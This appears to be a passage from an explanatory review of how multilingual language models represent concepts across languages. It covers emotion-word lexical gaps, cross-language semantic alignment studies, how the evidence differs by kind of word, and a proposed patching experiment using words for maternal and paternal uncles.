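The second row looks better than the first because the classifier also flags many ordinary words. A gap word above the threshold always ranks correctly against an ordinary word below it, so the ranking score of 0.76 must be at least 26/27 times the share of ordinary English words below the threshold. That share is therefore at most 79 per cent. If both figures come from the same probabilities, at least about 50 of the 235 ordinary words were flagged, and at most about a third of all flagged words were real gaps. Jung and colleagues intend the method to filter the list before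 human experts check it, which could save the experts work.

The number of gap words found also depends on how strongly the researchers penalised complicated classifiers. With the weakest penalty they tried, the method found only 11 of the Korean gap words and 19 of the English ones.

One of the two misses was the Korean 기고만장하다, which can mean "be enraged" or "be in one's glory", and only one of these meanings lacks an English word. The other was "lovesick", a compound whose parts the model may not have combined well.

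The study is at best suggestive about whether languages share concepts in a model. If a model gave every Korean emotion word the vector of the nearest English one, gap words should have had neighbours as close as those of other words. But a word can also lack a close neighbour because it is rare and the model has learned it badly. Even among ordinary words, the nearest neighbour was the correct translation only about 42 per cent of the time in the unrotated spaces. Jung and colleagues also dropped words with several translations, which removed many partial equivalents like "uncle". They tested only one pair of languages and one kind of word. They also did no patching, so the results don't show how a model uses the vector of a gap word.

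### Do ordinary translations mean the same thing?

Gaps, where a language has no word for a meaning, are the extreme case. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) measured how closely ordinary translations match, using 1,010 everyday concepts in 41 languages. They trained word vectors separately for each language, mostly on Wikipedia, so their evidence comes from how people write.

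The alignment of a concept between two languages measures how closely a word's similarities to its 100 nearest neighbours match the similarities between their translations. For example, "beautiful" has a similarity of 0.55 to "colourful" in English, but "beau" has a similarity of only 0.22 to "multicolore" in French. Alignment is the correlation between the two lists of similarities, calculated with neighbours from each language in turn and then averaged. Two sets of English vectors trained on different texts had an average alignment of 0.53, which is a more realistic ceiling than 1 for alignment between languages.

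Words for numbers, times and close relatives aligned best, with values between 0.49 and 0.84. The value was 0.37 for "dog", 0.32 for "sad", 0.28 for "water", and only 0.12 for "feather" and "branch". Languages aligned better when their speakers had similar cultures, which random noise in the vectors would not explain.

The measure agrees only moderately with human judgement. Its correlation with people's ratings of how similar translations are was 0.33 for 201 Dutch–English pairs and 0.29 for 192 Japanese–English pairs. A word can also score high even when two languages divide its meaning differently. "Aunt" is among the well-aligned words, although Chinese has different words for different kinds of aunt, much as it does for uncles.

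In a language model, these differences would appear in the part of a concept's vector that is specific to one language. Mathewson's analysis gives a rough idea of how large that part is. He divided the variation among vectors into what all words for a concept share, what all words in a language share, and a remainder. For words without context, the concept accounted for 44.7 per cent of the variation, the language for 25.7 per cent and the remainder for 29.6 per cent. The remainder would include differences in meaning like those Thompson and colleagues measured, but also the effects of ambiguous words, poor translations and noise.

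### Beyond picturable nouns

The strongest evidence for shared concepts comes from nouns. Other kinds of words have had weaker or fewer tests:

| Kind of word | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Picturable nouns | patching with single and averaged vectors, translations and definitions |
| Abstract and rare nouns | patching with averaged vectors, translations only |
| Adjectives | changes to features for "small" and its opposite; patches in short phrases |
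| Verbs | patches with verbs such as "must"; ordinary translation tests; logit lens |
| Emotion adjectives | similarity of vectors |
| Articles and prepositions | logit lens and features, with signs of less sharing than for nouns |

Studies disagree on whether concrete words are easier to translate. Thompson and colleagues found no relation between concreteness and alignment. Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that concrete meanings vary less across 35 languages than abstract ones. They attribute the disagreement to method, because they compared all 10,000 words in their sample with one another, whereas Thompson and colleagues used a smaller list and compared only near neighbours. *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* found better alignment for abstract nouns, which adds to the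 doubt that concrete words are easier. The reasons for caution about emotions, verbs and prepositions are more specific.

Speakers of two languages can't both point to an emotion the way they can to an object, so each language can group emotions in its own way. The 46 gap words in EVOKE show that this happens even in a fairly small vocabulary.

Verbs aligned worse than most other words in Thompson and colleagues' data, partly because languages build different details into them. English "go" is "gehen" in German if someone walks and "fahren" if they take a vehicle, so "go" alone in a translation prompt has no single correct translation. In NLLB-200, the average similarity of a concept's vectors across languages was 0.77 for words for people, 0.54 for verbs and 0.45 for pronouns and similar words. Mathewson got these figures by putting each word into the English sentence "I saw a … near the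 river", which suits nouns much better than verbs, but the concepts ranked similarly without the sentence. Body parts scored only 0.55, so some nouns that are easy to picture did no better than verbs.

A one-word prompt may be the wrong test for prepositions. The German for "on" is "auf" for a book on a table, "an" for a picture on a wall and "am" for a meeting on Monday. A vector taken from "on" quoted by itself contains none of this context, so a patch could fail simply because there was no definite meaning to transfer.

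### A proposed test with words for uncles

No published study appears to have patched vectors for gap words, so the following experiment is a proposal. It would test whether a model can carry a distinction from one group of languages to another when English has no separate words for it.

Turkish, Arabic and Hindi, like Chinese, have separate words for a mother's brother and a father's brother. In Turkish they are "dayı" and "amca". The experiment would adapt mean patching as follows:

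1. Average the vectors for "mother's brother" from Turkish, Arabic and Hindi prompts. No prompt should contain English or Chinese.
2. Do the same for "father's brother".
3. Insert each average into a prompt that translates "citron" (lemon) from French into Chinese.
4. Let the model write whole words, and calculate how much of the probability of all Chinese words for uncles goes to 舅舅, the mother's brother.

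If $q_m$ is this share after the first patch and $q_f$ the share after the second, the result is $\Delta = q_m - q_f$. Invented figures illustrate the two extremes:

| Inserted average | Share of 舅舅 if only "uncle" gets through | Share of 舅舅 if the distinction gets through |
|---|---|---|
| mother's brother | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| father's brother | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| $\Delta$ | 0 | 0.80 |

An ordinary word-set score for UNCLE could be the same in both columns. The comparison works because it looks inside the set.

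A low $\Delta$ would mean little if the model didn't know the words, so the researcher should first check that it can translate "dayı" into Chinese without a patch. She should also insert a vector for the English "uncle" to see how the model guesses when it has no information about the side of the family. A high $\Delta$ would suggest that the model doesn't translate through the single word "uncle", but it could still be using an internal equivalent of the English phrase "mother's brother", or separate links from each source language to Chinese.

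Kinship terms provide only a few such pairs, but the same design would work for some verbs. English uses "know" for both facts and people, while German has "wissen" and "kennen", Spanish "saber" and "conocer", and Chinese 知道 and 认识.

A concept that has a word in only one language can't be tested with a one-word translation. The researcher could instead patch a vector for "sobremesa" into Dumas and colleagues' definition prompt and have the model describe it in English. Raters who haven't been told the source word could then judge whether the text describes talk after a meal or only something close to it, such as a dessert or a conversation. "Sobremesa" suits this test better than "Waldeinsamkeit", whose parts mean "forest" and "solitude" and reveal most of its meaning. "Schadenfreude" would also be a poor choice because English writers use the word and often explain it.
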